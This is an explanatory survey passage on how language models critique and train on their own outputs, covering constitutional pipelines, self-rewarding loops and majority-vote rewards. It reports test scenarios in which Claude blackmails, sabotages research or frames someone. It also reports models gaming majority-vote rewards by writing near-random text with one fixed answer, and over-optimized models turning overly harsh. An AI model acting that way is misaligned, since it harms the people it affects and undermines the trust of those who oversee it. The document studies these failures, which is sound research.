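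Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests with planted errors. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes in the working of three DeepSeek-R1 models on grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the working stayed wrong but the final answer was right. When the mistakes were their own, the same models rarely recovered from faulty working. They did so on at most 1.9% of all problems, or 7% to 11% of the problems where the working had gone wrong.

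A stronger model may correct a smaller share of its own errors than a weaker one. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while two less accurate models, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, corrected 26.8% and 29.1% of theirs. The DeepSeek model made few errors, and they were probably the hard ones.

Planted errors can understate how often a critic misses real ones, even when it reviews another model's work. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review code that describes computer hardware. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs from a code-writing model (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to catch because they change one visible symbol, whereas real ones sit in code that a model wrote to look right.

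### Unused and missing knowledge

In the 1 + 1 example, the model has the knowledge to correct the error but doesn't use it. Adding "Wait" or moving the error to the user's message can prompt the correction. A fresh context should also work, because the model then receives the draft as someone else's text.

Neither remedy can supply knowledge the model lacks. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives a likely example from its own drafting. One session of a model drafted the text, and another reviewed it without seeing the earlier conversation. The reviewer found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the results tables. It missed that 7 of the 15 entries in the reference list had wrong author names, some of them invented.

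The model could catch the mismatched numbers using only the text on the page, but to catch a plausible invented co-author, it has to know who wrote the cited work. If it doesn't remember, rereading the entry in fresh contexts, with or without "Wait", gives it no grounds for rejecting the name. Looking up the paper would show whether the name is correct.

The example is imperfect because the first reviewer may also have failed to look for the errors. A later session assigned specifically to verify references did find them. Song thinks models tend not to question citations because they can't check them without outside tools.

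GPT-4 could repair some errors, such as its mistranslation of the Yoruba sentence about mice, only after better feedback had located them.

### Why a model would spare its own errors

Tsui attributes this failure to training text, which mostly shows finished answers and rarely shows a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in collections of training examples. The typical example had none in five conventional collections, but in two collections written by reasoning models it had 30 in one and 170 in the other.

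If this explanation is right, adding examples of self-correction to the training data should shrink the gap. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 pieces of reasoning containing corrections, and its blind-spot rate fell by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of these examples were about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, so the training seems to have taught a habit rather than new facts. The small gap in reasoning models is also consistent with this explanation.

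The habit appears to depend on whether the model represents the text as its own or the user's. Tsui compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B when the same error appeared in its own reply and in the user's message. Shifting the activity toward the user-message pattern raised the rate at which the model recovered from errors in its own replies on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. The word "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

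The training explanation is well supported for planted errors, but it may not extend to natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on worked solutions in which a planted mistake was followed by an admission and a correction. On small Sudoku puzzles, one model recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a model with ordinary training. In multiplication, another recognized 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones.

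The planted errors were fairly realistic. In multiplication, the program that generated them could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. Even when a model announced that it had made a mistake, it often wrote the same wrong step again. Examples of self-correction may therefore need to come from the model's own attempts. The 76.0% reduction could overstate how much such training helps in practice, because Tsui measured it on planted errors.

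*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, July 2026) gives a more mathematical explanation, treating an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. At step t, the matrix Jₜ describes how a change in the previous state affects the current one. Multiplying these matrices over a whole text gives a matrix F. Its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, indicates whether a disturbance grows or fades when F acts on it repeatedly.

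The theory predicts a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. It also predicts that a word such as "Wait" will restore correction exactly when

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ),

where κ measures how strongly the word disturbs the state. Petrova and Vejsiu report values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two conventionally trained models, with blind-spot rates above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, with rates below 10%. Tsui's explanation predicts the same split, so these four models can't decide between the theories.

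The theory also fits poorly with the result it was meant to explain. At ρ = 1.31 the threshold is negative, so any word should restore correction, and Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the threshold vacuous in that range. They explain the effect of "Wait" by assuming ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. In their proof, they treat an outside error as text and the model's own error as a disturbance, but Tsui inserted both as identical text.

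The reported data are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% for its four models before any intervention, but the individual rates average about 36%. The spectral account has little support so far.

### What a fresh context changes in a data loop

The easiest precaution in a data loop is to give the critic the draft in a new conversation, as a text to review, without the exchange that produced it. This removes the ownership effect, which is a model's tendency to leave an error uncorrected because it appears in the model's own reply. It can also reduce the inflated scores a model gives its own work when it judges that work in the same conversation.

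How much a recent model gains from reviewing its work in a fresh session is uncertain. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, documents and scripts with five planted errors each. A fresh session found 27.1% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28.3%. A second review in the original session found 22.7% and raised more false alarms than the fresh session. The fresh reviews were in English and the others in Korean, which may have distorted the comparison in either direction.

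Hiding the author by using a fresh context doesn't help a critic catch mistakes it would have made itself, because it would judge them correct whoever had written them. Jin and colleagues found that critics favoured their own errors even in fresh contexts.

At the recovery rates that Tsui measured for models' own errors, showing the model its drafts in a user's message would correct between 13 and 32 of the 300 errors in the earlier batch of 1,000 answers. A critic that only had to reject the wrong answers might do better, and so might a larger model. But most of the remaining errors are ones the model would judge correct in any context. Removing them requires information the model lacks, and a judge from another model family helps only where it has that information.

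## Constitutional pipelines that train on a model's own critiques and revisions

A written standard is one way to bring outside information into a data loop. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a training method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to fit a constitution, a short list of principles written by people. The rewritten answers become training data. Because the model interprets the principles for each answer, its blind spots can persist in how it applies them.

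### From a first draft to a trained model

Bai and colleagues began with a model trained on human ratings of helpfulness but not of harm. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a model wrote the rest. The helpfulness-trained model drafted an answer to each prompt, then critiqued and revised it four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.

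In one printed example, the prompt was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first recommended going at a busy time and taking small items such as gum and batteries. The first critique was that this gave practical help with a crime, and the first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. The second critique rated the new answer perfect, and the second revision changed little. The third critique was that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already did. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the last revision dropped the legal point.

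Bai and colleagues then used the revisions from all four rounds to fine-tune a pretrained model that had no chat training. They mixed in answers to ordinary requests so that the model would stay helpful.

The next stage replaced human judgments of harm with a model's. The fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a plain pretrained one, received both answers and a principle as a multiple-choice question and chose the less harmful answer. For the theft prompt, one answer might suggest food banks and the other lecture the user. If the feedback model gave the food-bank answer a probability of 0.8, then 0.8 became the label.

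Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The model could score any answer, so they used its scores as the rewards for reinforcement learning.

### What the critiques contributed

Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, a 52-billion-parameter one, and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. They didn't count how often. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large models showed no noticeable difference. They kept the critiques because these may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

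The critiques probably mattered so little because the revision request already instructed the model to remove harmful content. Even after a critique rated the answer about theft as perfect, the model was prompted to rewrite it again. A critique that misses a harm therefore does less damage here than in a loop that keeps or discards answers based on the critique. But if the model doesn't recognize a harm, it is also unlikely to remove it during revision.

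*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the condition for success as

R(f_rev(y)) > R(y),

where y is the draft, f_rev(y) is the revision, and R measures how well an answer meets the intended standard. The accuracy of the critique does not appear in this condition. What matters is whether the revision is better, and by whose measure.

Bai and colleagues scored successive revisions with a preference model trained only on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later improvements were harder to see by reading. Bai and colleagues warn that the scores become less reliable at high values, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

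Crowdworkers held their own conversations with pairs of the final models and chose the better reply at each step, making 18,409 comparisons across 24 versions. The model trained only on revisions was less harmful than the helpfulness-only model, but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. After reinforcement learning on AI labels, it was less harmful than both comparison models.

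This is good evidence that the full method works, though the comparison somewhat favoured it. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were harmless. The human labels used to train the rival model were collected when crowdworkers just chose the less harmful answer, which probably rewarded evasiveness.

When reinforcement learning went on too long, the models became too harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One model correctly rejected a claim of racial superiority and then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. This looks like over-optimization. Bai and colleagues got better answers by changing the labels, rewording some principles to discourage overreaction and using all 16 principles instead of one. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing,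 its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% made the trained models less extreme.

None of these results shows how often the feedback model preferred the more harmful answer. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons that researchers had written, and the larger ones scored close to a preference model trained on human labels. But a model could score well on those comparisons and still miss many of the assistant's own errors.

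### Written principles and human labels

Training on human preferences usually takes tens of thousands of judgments, too many for anyone to read and summarize. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that this method leaves the model's values unstated and passes on the biases of the people who made the comparisons. A constitution, by contrast, can be a page long. Anthropic argued in 2023 that explicit principles make a system's values easier to understand and adjust.

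The crowdworkers' old instructions had built a preference for evasive refusals into the human labels, and removing it would have required collecting new labels. With a constitution, the developers can instead edit a sentence and have the feedback model relabel everything.

*Living constitutions* also points out that AI feedback can only be as good as the model that provides it. Bai and colleagues considered AI supervision promising only if the supervisor's abilities keep up with those of the model it supervises and the supervisor keeps to the intended goals. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have barely observed. Developers can edit a principle only after someone has noticed a problem, and both models may miss it, so the case for the method depends heavily on the crowdworkers' ratings.

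### Correct according to a text

When the standard is a text, an answer can comply with every sentence of it and still be bad, whereas a wrong answer in arithmetic is wrong whatever the critic's instructions were. The critic may also misread a principle, or read it correctly and accept a harm that the text doesn't name.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of writing constitutions. The first constitution, derived from people's choices between chatbot answers, is a clear case of one that leaves harm unnamed. Its ten principles concern clarity, detail, politeness and relevance, probably because dangerous requests rarely come up in ordinary use. The second also draws on people's stated reasons for their choices and on a survey of the values people want AI to follow, and it includes a principle against giving false or harmful information.

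They ran the same pipeline with each constitution on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and then gave both versions 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Researchers who read the answers found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of those from the model trained on the style principles and 11% of those from the other model. In both cases, the prompts for drafts and revisions included instructions to be safe and refuse unsafe requests, but this evidently did not make up for the missing principle. The preference labels came from GPT-4.1-mini, a model from another company, but it judged by the same principles, so its independence from Mistral didn't compensate for the omission either.

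A critic can also overlook a factual error because its instructions concern something else. In another example from Bai and colleagues, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The model's critique cited the invasion of privacy but did not mention that the app was made up. The revision removed the app along with the rest of the advice. But if the same critic checked a polite history answer for harm, it would have no reason to question an invented date.

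Developers can check whether code follows some security principles by running the program, but no such test exists for whether an answer is wise or respectful. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends having models from several companies apply the same constitution to the same conversations. Where the models disagree, the constitution is probably ambiguous or incomplete. Agreement between models of one family is weaker evidence that the constitution is clear, because they may misread it in the same way.

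### Feedback that follows earlier training

A model may also judge its work by values it learned before it saw the constitution. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, encountered this while testing deliberately unusual constitutions, with principles such as gentle humour, postcolonial critique and attention to consequences seven generations ahead.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues adapted the Self-Refine loop of Madaan and colleagues to compare it with their own method. At first, the model's feedback sometimes addressed values it had probably learned in earlier training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of the principles supplied, and the results were worse. They don't report how often this happened. They rewrote the prompts so that the model had to go through the constitution principle by principle. With GPT-4.1-mini, the revised loop reduced violations from 7.7% to 1.4%.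 Since the model could apply the constitution when the prompt required it, it had earlier failed to use knowledge it had, as in the errors that the word "Wait" helped models correct.

Earlier training can also override a principle outright. When the same researchers replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a constitution, the model's answers became more combative, but it still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. This is reassuring for safety, but it also means that a constitution is only part of the standard a model uses to judge itself. A developer whose values differ from those of the earlier training therefore can't assume that the model's feedback reflects the new constitution.

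The *Reflect* method itself involves no training. The model answers with the constitution in its prompt, rates the answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and revises it if any rating is below 3. As judged by GPT-4.1, a larger model, this reduced GPT-4.1-mini's violation rate from 10.4% to 2.0% on one set of prompts and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 47.3% to 13.3% on another. The judge agreed with human raters on whether an answer violated a principle 81% to 89% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

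The self-ratings tended to flag violations that the judge didn't. When each answer is rated against many principles, even rare false alarms cause many needless revisions. If each of 12 ratings had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the loop would revise 46% of the answers that needed no change.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 revised answers, and its average score without a constitution in the prompt rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. But when they used fine-tuned models inside the *Reflect* loop, the final answers could be worse than those from a model without fine-tuning. They suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to mention the principles by name without following them, and that such answers passed the self-ratings.

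If this explanation is right, the training created a shared blind spot. The high score of 4.60 would also call for some caution, because the researchers think GPT-4.1 probably favours answers that list the principles explicitly. They offer the blind-spot explanation only as a possibility, and also suggest that nearly right answers are harder to criticize.

### Repeated emojis in an eight-billion-parameter model

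In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) tried a version of the 2022 pipeline on Llama 3-8B, a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's. Llama criticized and revised its own answers to about 11,000 harmful prompts, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the results. GPT-4o then chose the less harmful answer in each of about 6,000 pairs, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these choices without a separate preference model.

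The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell by about 40%, from 71% to 42%. Helpfulness, measured by the average score on a conversation benchmark, fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn of the conversation, where the score fell by 19%, compared with 3% in the first.

The final model also sometimes got stuck at the end of an answer, repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of Llama's final revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. After training on these revisions, the model repeated whole sentences.

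Llama both wrote the emojis and served as the critic, but the evidence suggests weak revisions and a missing quality check rather than a shared blind spot. The critique prompts asked about offensive and harmful content, which doesn't cover a row of smiling faces. The pipeline also had no step at which a critic could reject a bad revision, so the emojis entered the training data unchecked. To make a case for a shared blind spot, Zhang would have had to ask Llama to look for repetition and find that it still accepted the emojis.

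GPT-4o's role as judge in the second stage weakly supports this reading. Although it came from another company, it did not prevent the looping. But its instructions also concerned harm, and both answers it compared may have had the same fault. A short program that deletes repeated symbols might have been enough. Zhang proposes cleaning the revisions with a second model but did not test this.

Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but testing one model of one size can't establish that. Anthropic's larger model may have avoided the problem because of its size, as Zhang believes, or because its revisions contained no strings of emojis.

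### Constitutions in Claude's training since 2025

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that replaced the list of separate principles with a long document explaining the reasons behind them. Claude now uses this document to produce training data, including material that teaches the constitution itself, conversations where it might apply, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers.

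In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe parts of this process in detail. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. In one data set, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and Claude drafts an answer. A new instance of Claude then reads the exchange and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the answer.

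After training on this data, the model misbehaved in about 1% of cases. It misbehaved in 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting step, so nearly all of the benefit came from a model revising answers written by a copy of itself. In the tests, unlike in the training data, Claude itself faces the dilemma and has to act, so the gain is less likely to come only from Claude approving of its own style. The result also fits the 2022 finding that revisions can work well even when the critiques before them add little.

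Another experiment came closer to a shared blind spot. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude respond to situations resembling the tests and used a model judge to keep only responses in which Claude resisted temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses by the scores of the preference model used in Claude's training was even less effective. They believe that this preference model, like Claude, was poor at identifying the right behaviour in such situations. They don't report how many bad responses the preference model scored highly, so the size of any overlap between the two models' blind spots is unknown. Even a perfect filter might have helped only modestly, since the responses the judge selected already showed good behaviour.

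Adding instructions that led Claude to explain its ethical reasoning made the data from these test-like situations much more effective. The rate fell to about 3%, then to about 1% with more data. But training on situations so close to the tests did not improve the model's behaviour as much in a broader automated audit. The advice data did better on that audit with about 3 million tokens (word fragments), compared with 85 million for the test-like data. A held-out check can lose its value if developers write training data to resemble it.

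Claude also writes documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that follow it. In one experiment, training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. If Claude misunderstood a passage of the constitution, the mistake could recur across thousands of these documents. A new instance of Claude reviews each draft with the constitution in its prompt, but it could misread the passage in the same way.

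Anthropic asked outside experts for feedback on the constitution's text while writing it, but this feedback didn't cover the answers and rankings that Claude derives from the text. The company says it checks the resulting models through its own evaluations, investigations of alignment failures and research into the models' inner workings, and it promises to report gaps between the constitution and Claude's behaviour in documents such as its system cards. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

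## Training on a model's own verdicts

In self-rewarding training, one model answers prompts, scores its own answers and trains on the ones it scored highest. The updated model then fills both roles in the next round, so the critic changes during training, unlike the fixed feedback model that provides the AI preference labels in constitutional pipelines. The critic gets better each round if training also improves the model's judgment, but a model that overrates some kind of wrong answer learns to write more such answers each round.

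### Three rounds of self-reward

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a training pair, unless they tied. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The first model's verdicts produced 3,964 pairs for training the second model, and the second model's verdicts produced 6,942 pairs for training the third.

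GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 256 test prompts. It preferred the second model to the first in 55.5% of cases and the first in 11.7%, with ties in the rest. It preferred the third to the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. Yuan and colleagues also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and saw the same trend.

Some of this preference may have been for length, since the third model's answers were on average more than twice as long as the first's. Scores on tests with answer keys did not improve. Between the first and third models, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% in grade-school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues had expected flat or falling scores there, because their training prompts had little in common with these tests. The loop made answers more appealing to GPT-4 and to the researchers, but there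 is no sign that it made them correct more often.

The critic also seemed to improve. Its agreement with human rankings of paired answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the three models. But people wrote the answers in that test, so the test didn't measure how often the critic accepted the model's own mistakes.

A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, adds a third role in which the model judges its own judgments. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that this role was added because, if the judge stops improving, its feedback saturates and the generator starts to exploit it.

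### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure of how much a critic's verdicts are worth to a loop. For a generator G and a critic C, the generation-verification gap is

gap(G, C) = J(G weighted by C) − J(G),

where J is the average true quality of the outputs. The first term gives more weight to outputs that the critic scores highly. With a simple filter, accepted outputs get a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0. In a self-rewarding loop, C and G are the same model.

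In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the strict critic's filter raised the share of correct answers from 70% to 95.5%, a gap of 25.5 points. The lax critic's gap was 10.8 points.

A positive gap lets a loop improve because the weighted outputs are better than what the model usually writes, and the model can learn to imitate them. If the imitation falls short by at most δ, true quality rises by at least the gap minus δ. But a developer can't compute the gap from the critic's verdicts alone, because measuring J requires a held-out check.

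The gap depends on the model's answers to a question varying and on the critic recognizing the better ones. Each round of training makes the answers more alike and, as in the earlier revision example, leaves mostly errors that the critic can't recognize, so the gap shrinks. When Song and colleagues ran the loop on grade-school mathematics with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size.

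After training, the models were more likely to produce a right answer within their first few attempts at a problem, but less likely to produce one within a large number of attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the critic failed to recognize rare correct answers, so training discarded them. They also found that part of the first round's accuracy gain came from learning to present answers in the required format, which would look like better mathematics on a benchmark.

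### Tasks and models with little or no gap

Checking a factual answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving it. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models of different sizes on trivia questions, and the generation-verification gap stayed below one point for all of them, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Similarly, Song's fresh-context reviewer overlooked invented co-authors.

A model may gain nothing from its own verdicts even when a task is easy to check. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed four-by-four Sudoku in seconds, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from their own verdicts on these puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 17 percentage points over its initial 8.8% solve rate.

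Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether 14 models choose better among their own answers than a random draw would on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and open-ended requests. By their count, the model's choice had no statistically significant advantage in 54 of 56 tests. In mathematics, the answers chosen by the chat version of Llama 2 70B were right 36.6% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random ones.

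Many of these tests could easily have missed an advantage of one or two points, so the results don't show that the gap is zero. The strongest models had a small advantage on nearly every task. Song and colleagues' estimates for Qwen-2 72B were also small, at 2.1 to 2.5 points for any single way of asking for a verdict. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Models' verdicts on their own work often contain a little information.

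When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with more obviously wrong ones, the models chose better. That helps explain how self-rewarding training could work, since Yuan and colleagues' loop only had to put the best and worst of four answers in the right order. The result is also consistent with a shared blind spot, because the errors that confused the critic were ones the same model had generated, although any critic would catch obvious errors more easily.

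One way to widen the gap is to train the critic on known answers. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models both for solving mathematics problems and for correctly judging solutions. Qwen2.5-7B reached an average accuracy of 59.3% when trained on both tasks, compared with 56.7% when trained only to solve the same problems. Its verdicts were right 78.6% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, compared with 59.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rewards came from an answer key, so this method needs information that self-rewarding training tries to do without.

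### Majority votes as rewards

Majority-vote training does away with a separate judgment. The model answers the same question many times, and the loop treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards every attempt that reached it. Because the critic's only standard is the generator's most common answer, it shares the generator's blind spots completely and always accepts that answer, even when it is wrong.

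Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and scattered other answers 15% of the time. If its most common answer becomes the training label, sampling more attempts makes that wrong answer more likely to be chosen, from about 62% of the time with 32 attempts to about 96% with 1,000.

When the wrong answer wins, the vote accepts three quarters of the wrong answers and rejects every right one. Weighting the answers by these verdicts lowers accuracy from 40% to zero. The table shows the course of training if each round doubles the odds of the winning answer.

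| Round | Right answer | Favoured wrong answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 27.6% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 76.6% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 86.7% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 96.3% | 1.0% |

The average reward equals the favoured wrong answer's share, so it rises from 45% to 96%. After the first round, a vote among 32 attempts picks the wrong answer about 99% of the time. By the fifth, 42% of batches of 32 contain no right answer for the reward to strengthen. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, for a single question, this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right.

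The right answer wins the first 32-attempt vote by chance about 38% of the time, and training would then begin to entrench that answer instead of a wrong one.

### Training curves that rise and then collapse

Real training runs often go much better than this example. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 attempts per problem. They used three sets of mathematics problems and measured accuracy on three separate competition sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training.

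On two of the training sets, the model trained on majority votes closely matched the accuracy of a model trained on the true answers throughout training, and both peaked at about the same level. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the two models improved together at first. The vote-trained model's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. The vote-trained model's peak accuracy was about 75% of the other model's final accuracy.

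As accuracy collapsed, the reward suddenly jumped. The model had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Since its attempts at each problem all gave the same answer, they all earned the full reward.

This collapse, in which the model gives one answer to every question, is over-optimization. It differs from the worked example, in which the model already favoured a particular wrong answer to one question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another model trained on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B, which correctly worked out that a solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward. Lack of knowledge can't explain the error, because the right answer was in its working.

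### Wrong votes that cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why accuracy can rise even when many votes are wrong. Each training step adds up adjustments from many questions and applies the total to the whole model. At practical batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the training step still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

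They compared each vote-based step with the step that the true answers would have produced. Part of the vote-based step points in the same direction and part points elsewhere. In large batches, the size of the misdirected part relative to the true step approaches

ε (s_e / s_g) √(ρ_e / ρ_g),

where ε is the share of questions with a wrong vote. For a single question, s_e is the typical size of the misdirected adjustment and s_g that of the true one. The values ρ_e and ρ_g measure how far each kind of adjustment points the same way from question to question. If ρ_e is zero, the errors cancel out however common they are.

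Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of wrong rewards by reversing about 20% of the true ones. When they chose which rewards to reverse at random, the direction of the training step didn't change. When they penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the resulting step and the step from the true rewards fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

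A blind spot shared by the generator and critic may do little damage in a varied batch if each wrong answer is specific to its question. It does more damage when the same misconception affects many questions, or when training repeats the same few questions until their errors add up.

Training on true answers still produced a better model than training on votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 attempts rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 points with true answers. Training on votes mostly made the model give its most common answer more consistently. These runs were short and used only one model, from a family that sometimes improves even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

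### Remedies for majority-vote training

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and that knowing the correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find that step. Stopping early doesn't fix the weakness in the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* notes about its own runs.

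Shafayat and colleagues also tried taking the votes once, from the original model, and keeping them as fixed labels. Because these labels don't change with the model's answers, the model can't earn a high reward by answering 0 to everything. Training was much more stable than with updated votes, and accuracy was similar. In measurements by Wilson and colleagues, however, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but moved the model much less in the right direction.

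Another option is to train only where the vote is likely to be right. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the third of DAPO where the model's attempts agreed most, accuracy reached about the same level as with training on the whole set with true answers, and it didn't collapse in three passes through the data.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only if its share of the votes is high and well ahead of the runner-up's. In the common training algorithm that compares each attempt with its group, an attempt that gives the winning answer is reinforced in proportion to √((1 − q)/q), where q is that answer's share of the votes. An attempt whose winning answer has 20% of the votes is therefore reinforced four times as strongly as one whose answer has 80%, although it's much less likely to be right. Requiring a clear lead would prevent any positive reward in the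 worked example, where the shares are 45% and 40%.

None of these methods can overturn a confident wrong majority during training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check the attempts and gives verified ones more weight in the vote, which can change the winning answer. This method is most useful on hard problems, where wrong majorities are far more common.

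### Subtler errors and a fixed critic

Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's miss rate as a critic rose from 12% to 55% as the Qwen2.5 generator grew. The critic saw each problem and the generator's working, but not the reference answer. The miss rate levelled off among the three largest generators, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance: the 95% confidence intervals were 8% to 17% for the smallest generator and 44% to 66% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

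Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to a capability gap. A better generator makes subtler errors, which are harder for any given critic to catch, even if the two models share no weaknesses. As an invented example, suppose a small generator makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and the critic misses 5% of the obvious errors and 75% of the subtle ones. On average, it misses 12 of the 100 errors. A larger generator makes the same 10 subtle errors but only 4 obvious ones. With the same miss rate for each type, the critic now misses 55% of the errors. The expected number of missed errors falls from 12 to about 8, so the accepted data is better despite the higher overall miss rate.

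Song and colleagues similarly found that, with a fixed critic, the generation-verification gap among Llama 2 and Qwen-2 models shrank as the generator became more capable.

The capability-gap explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out correlated errors. Larger generators and GPT-4o-mini probably both make most of their mistakes on the hardest problems, so their errors would coincide more often than by chance, even if the models shared no training data. The scoring may also exaggerate the rise. The marking program required an exact match with the key, so some "errors" may have been correct answers in another format, or correct answers to problems with a faulty key. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong generator's few errors, and the critic would be right to accept them. Comparing several equally capable critics from different model families on the same wrong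 answers would help separate these explanations.

Training on accepted answers can make these misses more harmful. Rajput and colleagues simulated a simple classification task in which the critic initially missed 76% of errors. After eight rounds, 24.9% of the delivered answers were wrong when the loop trained only on corrections of rejected answers, and 29.6% were wrong when it also trained on answers the critic had accepted. Both rates were lower than the 33.4% without any training, whereas training on corrections had damaged the real language model.

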